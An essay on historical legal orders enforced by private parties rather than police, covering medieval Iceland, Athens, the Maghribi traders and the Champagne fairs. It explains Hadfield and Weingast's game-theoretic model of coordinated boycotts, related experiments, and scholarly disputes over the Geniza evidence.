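# Historical legal orders enforced by private parties without a central police

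## Law without police: the problem and the four cases

Several past societies had laws and courts but few or no officials to enforce court rulings. Medieval Iceland is the best-known example, and scholars often discuss it alongside classical Athens and two groups of medieval merchants. Suppose a farmer in such a society sells a neighbour a cow, the neighbour never pays, and he ignores a court ruling that he owes the price. In a modern country, the farmer could ask for a bailiff to seize goods to cover the debt, and the police would come if the neighbour barred the door. Without bailiffs or police, the farmer can take the cow back by force, which lawyers call self-help. He can also ask friends to come with him, or tell the whole district and hope that people stop dealing with the neighbour, so enforcement depends on what other people do.

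Modern states make rules, judge whether someone broke them, and carry out the judgment, but these three jobs need not go together. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a survey by the legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast, quotes a list that advisers to poor countries on legal reform still use: settled and public laws, a competent and independent judiciary, and a force able to execute judgments and keep the peace. This combination is fairly recent. The sociologist Max Weber described modern law as the end of a long process in which the state absorbed the separate legal orders of many smaller associations. Iceland had laws and courts but no force to execute judgments and keep the peace.

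### Four terms

Decentralised enforcement is punishment carried out by private people who each decide for themselves whether to take part. For example, a builder who leaves a roof half finished can lose his living because his customers each decide to stop hiring him, without anyone ordering them to.

Most of those customers had sound roofs. If they stay away because the builder cheated someone else, they are engaging in third-party punishment, which means punishing a wrong that did not harm them. Private enforcement often needs this, because a builder with fifty customers loses little business if only the one he cheated leaves.

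A classification is a statement that an act is or is not a punishable wrong. Hadfield and Weingast took the word from computer science, and their example is a spam filter, which sorts each email into one of two bins. "Classification institution" is their term for an identifiable person or body that classifies acts for a community, such as a court, or the law-speaker in medieval Iceland, whom the assembly chose to recite the law.

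A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a club secretary emails some news to ten members with the addresses hidden, each member learns the news but cannot tell whether the others have it. When the secretary instead reads the message aloud with all ten in the room, each member also knows that the others heard it. This matters for punishment because a boycott by one person is usually a waste of effort, and people hold back when they cannot tell whether anyone else will join.

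### Two obstacles

Punishing a wrongdoer exposes the punisher to loss or injury. A trader who stops dealing with a cheat may lose his cheapest supplier or his only contact in a distant port. The friend who helps fetch the cow may get hurt or start a quarrel with the neighbour's brothers. Everyone in the district gains if debtors learn to pay, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to leave the punishing to others.

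Some researchers answer that people like to see wrongs punished. Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in a range of cultures in which participants gave up their own money to punish bad behaviour. They find this explanation unsatisfying because a theory that starts from a taste for fairness does not explain where the taste comes from. A laboratory subject who gives up part of a small payment also risks less than a farmer who has to face an armed neighbour.

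The other obstacle is that people disagree about what counts as a wrong, even when no one is lying. If a delivery arrives a week late, a buyer with a full warehouse may barely notice, while a buyer who orders stock only when he needs it may lose a sale and feel cheated. Both reactions are reasonable, and an outsider who hears the complaint cannot easily tell whether the seller deserves a boycott.

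Each obstacle makes the other worse. If half the customers think the seller did nothing wrong, the seller stays in business even when the other half boycott, and the boycotters have little reason to make that sacrifice again. A public verdict can clearly help with the disagreement. It is harder to see whether it can also give people a reason to join a boycott, and Hadfield and Weingast built a formal model to show how it might.

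### The four cases

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, which included Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) describes them as trading across the Mediterranean, from Iberia to Constantinople, in the eleventh century. There is no census of them. They used fellow traders as overseas agents. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) would have an agent in Palermo sell his goods there, and could not easily check the price the agent reported. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders punished cheats themselves, through a collective boycott. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Jewish and Muslim courts judged many of the disputes and helped to enforce the contracts.

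The Champagne fairs were a yearly round of markets in the county of Champagne, east of Paris, that flourished in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Most people there were visitors, above all from Italy and Flanders, who went home after each fair. In a much-cited 1990 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North, with Weingast, a private judge settles disputes and keeps a record of who has behaved badly, and merchants punish offenders by refusing to trade with them. But the counts of Champagne had their own officials at the fairs, and some historians doubt that enforcement was private at all. The term "law merchant" is confusing, as Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) notes, because it usually means the rules and courts said to have governed medieval merchants across borders, but in the 1990 model it is also the name of the judge.

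Iceland had common laws and courts but no common executive from about 930 until 1262–64, when its people accepted the Norwegian king. Seshat's *Icelandic Commonwealth*, an entry in a database of past societies, gives common population estimates of 5,000 to 20,000 at the start of this period and 40,000 to 70,000 at the end. The only fairly reliable figure is 4,560 tax-paying farmers around 1100, which assumes that a medieval "hundred" meant 120; if it meant 100, the figure would be 3,800. Courts sat at regional assemblies and a yearly general assembly, the Althing. The winning party had to carry out the sentence with help from kin and a chieftain. The heaviest sentence was outlawry, which removed a person's legal protection so that others could harm him without penalty.

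Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC was by far the largest of these communities, with perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century and several times as many women, children, resident foreigners and slaves. Juries of several hundred ordinary citizens judged its lawsuits. Hadfield and Weingast say it had a good deal of legal order but no specialised enforcement agency. A man who won a private suit generally had to enforce the judgment himself. Athens did have some officials who could jail or execute people, so how private its enforcement was is debatable.

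### What the evidence is made of

Nearly everything known about the Maghribi traders comes from a storeroom, or Geniza, in a synagogue in Fustat. Jews put discarded writings there if the pages might contain the name of God, and many ordinary business papers went in too. S. D. Goitein, one of the two leading scholars of the collection, estimated that it held about 1,200 more or less complete business letters from the eleventh to the thirteenth centuries. The other, Moshe Gil, published 818 traders' documents, most of them from the eleventh century. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), these are mainly letters between merchants and their overseas agents, with 55 accounts and only 26 court documents. Nobody deposited papers systematically, and no trader's complete correspondence survives.

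The 26 are weak evidence that traders seldom sued, because a synagogue storeroom is an unlikely place to find the files of a Muslim court. Edwards and Ogilvie later argued that the Geniza can't be used to measure how much legal enforcement mattered, because some papers survived and others didn't. Greif objects that in 2008 they had read the same papers as proof that the courts were widely used. His complaint about consistency is fair, but the selection problem remains and weakens confident claims on either side. The letters may also be biased, since a merchant writing to a business partner had his own reputation to protect.

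For the fairs, historians work from charters and court records, which are biased in roughly the opposite direction. Charters record what rulers promised or ordered, so they make rulers prominent even though the promises may have come to nothing. Court records cover only the quarrels that reached a court. If a merchant quietly stopped dealing with a cheat, no register recorded it. Anyone who counts documents from the fairs will therefore find public enforcement more easily than private enforcement, whichever was actually more common.

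The Icelandic evidence is late. In *History*, a survey chapter on medieval Iceland, Antonsson dates the earliest Icelandic written source, Ari Þorgilsson's *Book of Icelanders*, to between 1122 and 1133, some two centuries after the traditional founding date of the Althing. Ari wrote it for the country's two bishops and described an orderly settlement under law. Grágás, the surviving collections of Icelandic law, is limited, like all law books, because it records rules rather than behaviour. Historians disagree about how far to trust it even on the number of chieftaincies, which it gives as thirty-nine. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson compared the chieftains named in the sagas and proposed fifty to sixty until the mid-eleventh century, while Gunnar Karlsson defended a figure close to that in Grágás.

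The sagas are prose narratives. The best known, the sagas of Icelanders, were mostly written in the thirteenth century about people who lived two or three hundred years earlier. Antonsson writes that since the 1980s historians have used them to study how Icelandic society worked, following William Ian Miller and Jesse Byock in particular. The so-called contemporary sagas are closer to the events they describe, which run from the late twelfth century to the end of the Commonwealth, but those were years of growing conflict between great families. Both kinds of saga depend on quarrels for their plots, and a case in which the loser paid on time gave a storyteller little material, so the sagas probably make enforcement look bloodier and less reliable than it usually was.

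The main evidence for Athens is about a hundred courtroom speeches, many written by professionals for clients. Rich men's disputes are over-represented. Each speech gives one side, and usually neither the opponent's reply nor the verdict survives. Historians can still use a speech they do not believe. A litigant who said he was beaten when he went to seize a debtor's goods may have invented the beating, but he needed several hundred Athenian jurors to find the story plausible, so it is evidence of what they thought normal.

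### Law as what the state enforces

Economists and political scientists took up these cases because many of them had defined law as the rules that a government enforces. By that definition, a society without police may have customs but has no law. OUPblog's *Legal order* traces the assumption that law requires a government to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that peace depends on individuals handing their powers to an all-powerful central government. Hadfield and Weingast (2013), in *Law without the State*, say that most social scientists take this assumption for granted. Even some scholars who study cooperation without government share it. Robert Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes by their own norms, and he presented this as order in the absence of law. Sceptics about international law likewise argue that it is not really law because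 no world government enforces it.

Other writers defined law differently, and which cases qualify depends on the definition. Weber required a group of people specially empowered to enforce the rules, though a family or a religious body could supply them as well as a state. It is doubtful that Iceland met that test. The anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel required only that someone have a socially recognised privilege to use physical force against a rule-breaker, and an Icelander who killed an outlaw seems to qualify. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified law by a second layer of rules about how to make, change and enforce the ordinary ones. Joseph Raz, also a philosopher, thought that all legal systems ultimately rest on force, but that the force need not be central. He thought a legal system must have an institution that applies the rules, such as a court.

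Hadfield and Weingast side with those who define law by its institutions rather than by the force behind them. *Collective Punishment* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011) argues that a definition based on central coercion fails to separate order that grows out of habit from order that people deliberately create. Villagers may come to know by habit whose turn it is at the well, or they may meet, change the rota and name a person to settle arguments about it. Neither involves police, but only in the second case can people decide to change the rule and expect behaviour to follow.

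Foreign donors had spent billions of dollars on building the rule of law in poor and post-communist countries, largely by setting up courts, codes and enforcement agencies. Hadfield and Weingast judge the results to be mostly failures. If law requires a capable government first, then the advice to a badly governed country is to become well governed, which is not useful advice. Economic historians also had to explain what kept medieval merchants honest enough to trade over long distances. Masten and Prufer (2014) point out that this trade flourished in Europe between roughly the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, when political units were small and fragmented and some of the best opportunities arguably lay beyond the reach of any effective authority.

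Policymakers quickly took up these answers. The World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, and Edwards and Ogilvie note that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet critically checked the evidence behind it. That should make readers cautious about all of the cases. Scholars who wanted examples of order without the state looked for them in places where the sources are thin enough to allow more than one reading.

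Changing the definition does not settle the matter either. For Hadfield and Weingast, a legal order exists only where people's conduct actually follows an institution's classifications, so a court whose verdicts everyone ignores does not count, however good its procedures. Their definition allows for law in Iceland or at a trade fair, but the evidence of whether losers there paid, and who made them pay, has to come from the letters, charters, sagas and speeches. Hadfield and Weingast do not claim that private enforcement is better. They write that an official force may make a legal order more stable or may undermine it.

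## How a public verdict can coordinate private punishment

The model in Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012) has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade with him repeatedly. There are no police, and the buyers cannot jointly hire any. If the seller cheats, each buyer can only stop buying from him for a while, and the two must decide separately and simultaneously whether to do so. Neither buyer cares about the other or about fairness, and A's losses do not affect B's business. B will therefore punish the seller for cheating A only if B expects to gain by it.

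Suppose each buyer pays 60 in advance for goods worth 100 to her, and a proper delivery costs the seller 35. One time in five, the seller has a chance to save that 35, perhaps by using thinner packing, but doing so leaves the goods worthless to the buyer. If he always takes the chance, a buyer receives goods worth 80 on average for her 60, a gain of 20 per round. She therefore keeps buying from a seller she knows will sometimes cheat her, and a boycott costs her 20 for every round it lasts.

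V is the value of the goods, P the price, c the seller's cost, and θ (theta) the chance of a shortcut that the buyer would call cheating. Trading with an undeterred seller gives the buyer V(1 − θ) − P per round. The symbol δ (delta) measures how much people value next round's money today, so at δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now.

An honest seller earns P − c, here 25, from each buyer in each round. If he cheats one buyer and both boycott him in the next round, he saves 35 today and loses 50 later, which counts as 45, so he would have done better to stay honest. In general, two rounds of honest dealing bring him 2(P − c) + 2δ(P − c). Cheating once and then losing both customers for a round brings P + (P − c). Subtracting one from the other shows that honesty pays when

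2δ(P − c) > c.

A boycott by one buyer costs the seller only 22.5, less than the 35 he saves by not delivering properly, so it does not deter him. Hadfield and Weingast's 2011 draft of *What is Law?* gives equivalent conditions as limits on the seller's cost of proper delivery, which are about 28 and 39 with these numbers. If proper delivery cost less than 28, either buyer could deter him alone, and if it cost more than 39, even a joint boycott would fail. The model covers the range in between, where punishment works only if both buyers take part.

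### Why private judgment fails

The obvious plan, which can work in theory, is for both buyers to boycott for a round whenever either feels cheated. According to the folk theorem in game theory, when people deal with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future, threats of later punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that leaves each person better off than the worst the others could force on him. Honest trade can be one such pattern, but the theorem does not explain why anyone would come to expect it rather than another.

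Hadfield and Weingast think the plan would fail in practice. Once the seller has cheated A, she cannot recover her 60. She would lose another 20 by boycotting him, and he would be just as tempted to cheat when the boycott ended. Both buyers do better to accept the loss and keep buying, and the seller knows it. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, because nobody would want to carry it out when the time came.

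Theorists often strengthen a weak threat by adding more threats. Buyers punish a buyer who skips the boycott, then punish anyone who fails to punish her, and so on. The 1990 law merchant model relies on such strategies. Hadfield and Weingast rejected this approach in their draft, partly because they found it hard to explain, from outside the theory, why people would behave this way. The seller won't help punish a buyer who skips the boycott either, because he earns more when boycotts fail.

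Even a credible threat would be of little use here, because nobody could tell what would trigger it. B cannot check A's complaint about thin packing, and the seller could not have foreseen it. A's announcement that the seller cheated her does not help, since he has already made his choice by then and cannot avoid offences he cannot predict. Hadfield and Weingast make the same criticism of most earlier models of reputation, which assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is.

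### What the institution adds

They therefore add a classification institution with no power to enforce its rulings. Their examples include village elders, a Dutch merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg. The institution publishes enough rules or past decisions for the seller and the buyers to predict how it would rule on a new case. In each round, the buyers pay, the seller finds out whether a shortcut is available and decides whether to take it, and both buyers see what he delivers. If buyer A feels cheated, she complains and the institution announces its ruling. If she is content, nobody asks for a ruling. After a ruling of "wrongful", both buyers boycott the seller for the next round.

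This solves the problem of prediction, since the seller and both buyers now work from the same list of offences. In some situations, a shared rule is enough. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) gives the example of drivers in a new society, who are likely to obey a rule to drive on the right because they want to avoid collisions. The buyers need more than a shared list, because joining a boycott leaves a buyer 20 worse off that round.

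What she can gain is a better-behaved seller. Let r be the share of cases in which the institution agrees with a buyer who thinks the seller has cheated her. If r is 1, a seller who fears the boycott never cheats her at all. If r is 0.5, he gives up half of the shortcuts that harm her. Her gain each round is Vθr, or 20r in the example. At δ = 0.9, a steady gain that starts next round is worth nine times its amount today, so the improvement is worth 180r to her. It costs her 20 now. The boycott pays if 180r is at least 20, so r has to be at least one ninth, or about 0.11. The general condition is

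r ≥ (1 − δ)[V(1 − θ) − P] / (δVθ),

and the 2011 draft has the same bound for a buyer who joins a boycott that is already under way.

This threshold is low. A buyer can have good reason to support an institution that would reject eight of her nine complaints, because nothing else protects her. The required r rises quickly as buyers become less patient. At δ = 0.5 the improvement is worth only 20r, and r would have to be 1. In this example, though, a joint boycott stops deterring the seller before that point, once δ falls to 0.7. The buyers would still support the institution there if r were at least about 0.43.

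The calculations so far depend on one boycott making the seller behave well from then on, but it is not obvious why a boycott by B over A's goods would do that. Hadfield and Weingast's explanation depends on r being private. Only B knows how well the institution suits her, so A and the seller have to judge from what she does. If B boycotts after a ruling in A's favour, they conclude that the institution still suits her well enough to make a boycott worthwhile. If she keeps buying, they conclude that it does not and that she will never boycott again. A then has no reason to boycott alone, so the seller has nothing to fear and B is again cheated one time in five. B therefore joins the boycott to keep the protection she expects to need herself.

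The psychologists Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) similarly argue from laboratory work, in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, that punishing someone for wronging a stranger serves the punisher's own interests.

### Doubt about the other buyer

Each buyer also has to consider the chance, ρ (rho), that the other has privately given up on the institution. A boycott then secures the future gain only with probability 1 − ρ, so the lowest acceptable r is its earlier value divided by 1 − ρ. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will take part, B needs an r of 0.22 instead of 0.11, which is still modest. A buyer the institution always agreed with would boycott even if she thought the other had only a one in eight chance of joining her.

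The seller is much more sensitive to doubt than the buyers are. He faces a joint boycott only if both buyers still support the institution, which has probability (1 − ρ)². Counting only that risk, his expected loss is 45(1 − ρ)², which falls below the 35 he saves by cheating once ρ passes about 0.12. If he also counts the chance that one buyer boycotts alone, the threshold rises to about 0.22. In this example, the seller starts cheating while the buyers are still quite willing to punish him. The buyers therefore have a reason to make any boycott conspicuous, so that he believes they are willing.

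### Why the rulings have to resemble law

Hadfield and Weingast argue more broadly that an institution can coordinate private punishment only if its rulings have qualities that people already associate with law. In 1964 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight of them. Rules should be general, stable, public, clear, consistent and possible to obey; they should apply to future conduct; and officials should apply them as announced. Philosophers usually defend these qualities by arguing that people need rules they can follow, or that rulers need limits. Hadfield and Weingast instead derive several of them from the buyers' need to judge whether a boycott is worthwhile.

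A rule that any delivery more than four days after the contract date is late counts as general, because it covers goods and buyers that its makers never considered. B needs general rules, or past rulings with a clear enough pattern, to estimate r for disputes that have not happened yet. If each ruling is made without regard to the others, she cannot estimate r with any confidence, and she keeps her 20. She also pays today for protection over many rounds, which is a bad deal if the rules keep changing. The seller can avoid only offences he can foresee, so the rulings have to apply to future conduct and match the announced rules.

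Openness matters because the people who run the institution do not know the buyers' private circumstances, such as why thin packing ruins A's goods. Unless A can explain this to them, with some chance of changing their minds, they will agree with her only by luck. They must also reason impersonally, so that anyone who works through the same facts reaches the same answer. A cannot offer her private judgment as the standard, since B could not reproduce it. Somebody must also have final authority over what a ruling means. If A and B read the same ruling differently, B may stay out of a boycott only because she misread the ruling, and A can no longer tell whether B has given up.

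The need for stable and predictable rules follows closely from the mathematics, because without them a buyer has no reliable value of r to use. The argument for impersonal reasoning is weaker. Hadfield and Weingast concede that with only two buyers and one seller, an institution that answered questions without reproducible reasons might work as well. They object that this would be costly, would make traders disclose private business, and would probably overwhelm the institution in a large market. Any claim about how much ambiguity the arrangement could survive is also conjecture.

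The rules only have to protect the people whose help the boycott needs. If the institution ruled only on wrongs to A, B would not support it. But suppose there is a third buyer, a peasant, and A and B can deter the seller without him. The institution can then ignore the peasant's complaints, and A and B will still enforce its rules. Punishment can even sustain a rule that harms the whole group. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed a standard group investment game so that every contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group. People contributed more when they could punish one another.

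### What the proof leaves open

Hadfield and Weingast prove that a stable system of boycotts is possible. If the buyers and the seller already expect cheating to lead to a boycott, none of them gains by acting differently. But other beliefs would be just as stable. If neither buyer expects the other to boycott, neither has a reason to start, and the seller cheats whenever he can.

The 2011 draft partly explains how boycotts begin. A boycotts alone for a round, names the institution whose rules she is following, and boycotts again in the next round in the hope that B will join. Losing two rounds of trade makes boycotting less attractive to her. With the same numbers, A needs an r of at least 0.23 if she is sure B will join and 0.47 if she thinks there is an even chance, while B needs only 0.11. The rules must therefore suit the first mover fairly well, but B will not join if they suit her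 at B's expense. The published model leaves out this opening move. In their later review, Hadfield and Weingast write that they do not yet know how to build legal order where none exists.

The proof also assumes that the boycott needs every buyer. B takes part because the boycott would fail without her and everyone would see that she had stayed out. If there were fifty customers and a boycott by thirty could ruin a cheat, one customer's absence would hardly matter, and each could again leave the punishment to the others. Most historical communities were closer to this case.

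Other assumptions make the buyers' problem easier than it usually is. Everyone sees what the seller delivered, whereas the Maghribi traders could not easily check on their overseas agents. Buyers complain only when they believe they were cheated; the draft explicitly excludes buyers who threaten a boycott to extort money from an honest seller. The seller cannot retaliate against those who boycott him. Hadfield and Weingast have applied the model to Athens, but a losing party there could retaliate, as in Iceland.

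The model also leaves out people who obey out of respect for rules. Its seller obeys only because he fears a loss, and a community that included such people would have fewer cheats to deter. How much such respect matters is disputed. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 participants to separate such respect from incentives, social expectations and concern for others.

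### Evidence from the laboratory

The experiments closest to the model are by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, who used a game based on Weingast's work from the 1990s. The game has a leader and two responders. The leader can take from one responder, who loses 6 while the leader gains 3, and can pass 1 of those 3 to the other responder as a bribe. The responders then decide separately whether to pay to challenge the leader, who fails only if both do. As in Hadfield and Weingast's model, punishment requires help from someone who was not harmed. The experiment is a harder test in one respect, because the leader can bribe that person.

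In Cason and Mui (2007), *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, leaders left both responders alone only 7 percent of the time when the responders could not communicate. This rose to between 25 and 37 percent when responders could exchange non-binding messages about whether they meant to resist, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader's decision.

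A larger study, Cason and Mui (2012), *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, added 378 participants who played repeatedly in the same groups and compared them with 144 from the earlier work. Both responders resisted 48 to 70 percent of the time when both had signalled that they intended to, but at most 4 percent of the time when the bribed responder had not. Much of that gap may arise because the people who signal an intention to resist are those who already plan to.

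Comparing sessions with and without messages gives better evidence. When the experimenters regrouped people every round, leaders took from someone 92.5 percent of the time without messages and 75.3 percent with them. When groups stayed together for all 50 rounds, the rate was 67.4 percent without messages and below 45 percent with them. In a follow-up, Cason and Mui replaced each individual player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer by leaders.

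The punishers themselves sent all of these messages. A ruling from a neutral body might work better because it also settles whether the leader did wrong, or it might work worse because it does not reveal who is willing to act. The experiments don't show which is true, but they do make it plausible that people join a costly punishment more readily when they have reason to expect others to join.

Leaders also retaliated against responders who resisted. Among the eight-round games in which the leader mostly kept taking, only the bribed responder resisted at the start in nine. In eight of those nine, the leader then targeted that responder. When the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance in the later rounds rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. This poses a difficulty for Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which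 buyers must be able to see who joined a boycott, because in most real communities the wrongdoer would see it too.

In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) studied the temptation to leave punishment to others, and noted how little empirical work there was on coordinating punishment. Two players each had 40 points and could send 16 to the other, which the experimenters tripled. If both sent, each ended with 72. If only one did, the sender ended with 24 and the other with 88. Either one or three uninvolved people then decided whether to punish. In the United Kingdom, people punished less often and less heavily when there were three of them than when there was one, but in India they punished more. In both countries, when the rules allowed it, some of them also punished those who had not punished a cheat.

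In that game one person could punish a cheat without help, so it is more like the market with fifty customers than the market with two. The British result is what one would fear in such a market, but given the Indian result, it isn't safe to assume that people everywhere will behave that way.

*Normative Conflict & Feuds*, by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, reports an experiment in which participants contributed to a common fund and could punish one another. When more than one rule about contributions was plausible, punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud. The threat of a feud kept people cooperating, but according to the journal version (2012), the cost of feuding cancelled out the whole gain. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's starting point, that private punishment goes badly when people differ over what deserves it. The experiment did not test whether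 an announced ruling would have prevented the feuds.

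## Collective boycott among the Maghribi traders

A merchant in eleventh-century Fustat who wanted to sell flax in Sicily could sail with it or send it to an agent there. Sending it spared him the cost and danger of the voyage. The agent unloaded the goods, paid customs duties and bribes, found storage, and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. But the agent could also misreport the price, neglect the goods or disappear with them.

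A merchant who expected his overseas agent to cheat him would keep his goods at home, and both men would lose a profitable trade. Agents therefore also needed an arrangement that would convince merchants of their honesty before the goods left port.

### Greif's coalition

In his 1989 article, Greif called the boycotting group a coalition and described its rules as an implicit contract. He did not claim that the traders ever explicitly agreed to them. In the definition that Edwards and Ogilvie quote, members hired only one another as overseas agents and never hired an agent who had cheated a fellow member. A known cheat who later traded as a merchant became a kind of commercial outlaw, since members who handled his goods could cheat him without the others holding it against them.

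The traders wrote to one another constantly about prices, ships and other traders. Greif cites a measurement in which about 15 percent of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour, more than any subject except the reporting of transactions. A merchant considering a new agent could ask people who knew the man's family and past dealings.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a small mathematical model to explain why a merchant who cared only about his own profit would join a boycott. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, restates the model's equations. In each period, a merchant can hire one agent and offers him a wage. The agent holds the goods, so he can always collect his wage. He can deal honestly and take the wage, or he can cheat and take a larger sum, and the merchant then fires him.

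Suppose that an agent gains 100 by cheating, that the discount factor δ is 0.9, that an agent without work earns nothing, and that an honest agent keeps his job for good. A wage of W in every period, starting now, is worth W/(1 − δ), or 10W, today. If no merchant ever rehires a cheat, an agent who cheats gets 100 once and nothing afterwards, so a wage of 10 is just enough to keep him honest.

Now suppose that other merchants ignore the theft and that a cheat who is looking for work finds it with probability h in each period. Let E be the value to him of having a job, U the value of looking for one, and α (alpha) the gain from cheating. Then

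U = hE + (1 − h)δU,

and honesty pays when E is at least α + δU. Substituting W/(1 − δ) for E and solving for the lowest sufficient wage gives

W = α[1 − δ(1 − h)].

If an agent who cheats has a 50% chance of finding work in each period, the merchant has to pay a wage of 55 to keep him honest. If the agent would find work at once, the wage has to be 100, which is as much as he could steal.

The threat of a boycott can therefore determine whether merchants use overseas agents. Suppose an honest agent adds 40 to a merchant's profit before wages. The merchant will hire him if a wage of 10 is enough to keep him honest under the threat, but not if it takes a wage of 55 without it. The threat also benefits the agents, because they would have no work without it.

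With these numbers, a merchant has no reason to turn a cheat away. A man who cheated somebody else last year would also stay honest for a wage of 10, since he too would lose his job for good if he cheated again. The merchant would be indifferent between him and an honest man, which would make the boycott fragile. Greif therefore allowed for jobs that end by chance, for instance because a merchant goes bankrupt or moves his trade elsewhere. Suppose one job in ten ends this way in each period, and an honest agent then has an even chance of new work in each period while a cheat has none. The honest agent now needs a wage of 10.8 to stay honest and the cheat needs 19. The cheat needs higher pay because a job is worth less to a man who will never get another.

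A merchant who joins this boycott saves 8.2 a period, whereas each buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's model had to give up 20 to join one, so Greif's merchants are not tempted to leave the punishment to others. But they save this amount only because each expects the rest to refuse to hire the cheat. If they all expect only the victim to react, a cheat costs no more to hire than anyone else, and nobody has a reason to avoid him.

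### A gap in the model, and a repair

Harbord noticed that the wage difference explains why a merchant avoids an agent who cheated someone else, but not why the victim fires him when nobody else saw the theft. Greif himself reports that replacing an agent was costly, so a merchant who thought only of future profit would keep the thief. Agents would foresee this, and all of them would cheat.

Harbord's repair uses a detail from Greif's own account, that the traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. A cheat will pay if the compensation is less than he would lose by giving up all future work, and he gains nothing from the theft if it is at least as large as what he took. Compensation also works better than permanent exclusion when accusations are mistaken. Under permanent exclusion, a falsely accused honest man leaves the market forever, and once too many have gone, merchants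 run out of honest agents to hire and trade collapses. But compensation lets a merchant profit by inventing a complaint. Harbord suggests that the rule about cheating the cheats may have discouraged this, since it also applied to accused merchants.

The wage is also a simplification. Greif cites a calculation that about 75 percent of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which two traders handled each other's goods without pay. In these relations, a trader stood to lose his friends' service. Among Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the letters, 71 percent worked both as merchants and as overseas agents, compared with 21 percent in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. A man who did both had goods and money in the hands of other people, who could punish him by keeping them.

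### Three disputed episodes

Greif's direct evidence that traders shunned cheats consists mainly of five episodes in the letters. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of these shows a coalition. Greif answered them case by case in 2012, often citing the original Arabic or a different translation. The exchange is bad-tempered, and much of it is about the meaning of single words.

Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He wrote about this to Hayyim, a former business associate, complaining that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation. In another letter he wrote that no one in those lands would go into partnership with him. Greif interprets this treatment as punishment by people Abun had not harmed.

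Edwards and Ogilvie treat the case as a legal matter in which damage to Abun's reputation only supplemented the law. In the translation they used, someone wrote to Hayyim because of what he had heard in the "court" of the head of the Jerusalem yeshiva, the Jewish authority there. They also say that the charge was robbing the government and that the elder may not have been a trader. Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which means any place where people gather, and that Abun only feared what might happen if rumours reached the authorities. Greif is probably right about the word, but he grants that a court could sit in a majlis. Gossip from the yeshiva head's majlis must also have carried more weight than gossip from a harbour.

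Greif's argument about distance is weaker. He had written that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abun, while Edwards and Ogilvie find a reaction only some 315 miles away. Greif answers that even if Hayyim was in Alexandria, he would surely have told his brothers in Sicily. That is plausible, but it does not document any cancellations by Sicilian merchants.

Goldberg (2011) took a middle position in *Making Reputation Work*, arguing that the business community did use its power as a group to enforce good conduct, but in a rather different way than Greif proposed. In an earlier dissertation, which Greif quotes, she wrote that known dishonesty may have led others to cut all ties with a man. Her example was Abun, who cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. If the charge was the reason, he was still being punished after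 he had been cleared, which is a serious fault in any system that relies on rumour.

Another episode, from around 1040, involved both a lawsuit and something like a boycott. Yaqub ibn Allan, in Fustat, accused his overseas agent Yahya ben Musa, in the Tunisian port of al-Mahdiyya, of failing to send on the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had become hostile and that those who owed money were conspiring to withhold it. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the hostility followed the arrival of a power of attorney about a different matter, and that the debtors were withholding money from the estate of Yahya's father. Greif had written "[me]" where the letter refers to the estate. He replies that this makes no difference, because Yahya was responsible for his father's obligations. He adds that Goitein and Gil both took the letter to be mainly about Yaqub's complaint.

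The two men's demands of the Jewish court are more revealing than their dispute over whose money it was. Yaqub had appealed to the court several times without result. He now threatened that, unless it settled the matter, he would tell Jewish communities in east and west about Yahya's conduct, above all in Jerusalem, where almost every community had representatives. He also threatened to go to a Muslim court. Yahya wanted a judge to convince the other traders that he was innocent. He wrote that he would do whatever the court imposed, because he wished only to clear his name.

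Both men treated the Jewish court as a body whose opinion other traders would respect, which is close to the role Hadfield and Weingast give to a classification institution. Neither seems to have expected the court itself to seize anything. Reputation could also hurt the accuser. The head of the North African Jewish community comforted Yahya by telling him that people remembered Yaqub's earlier, similar claims.

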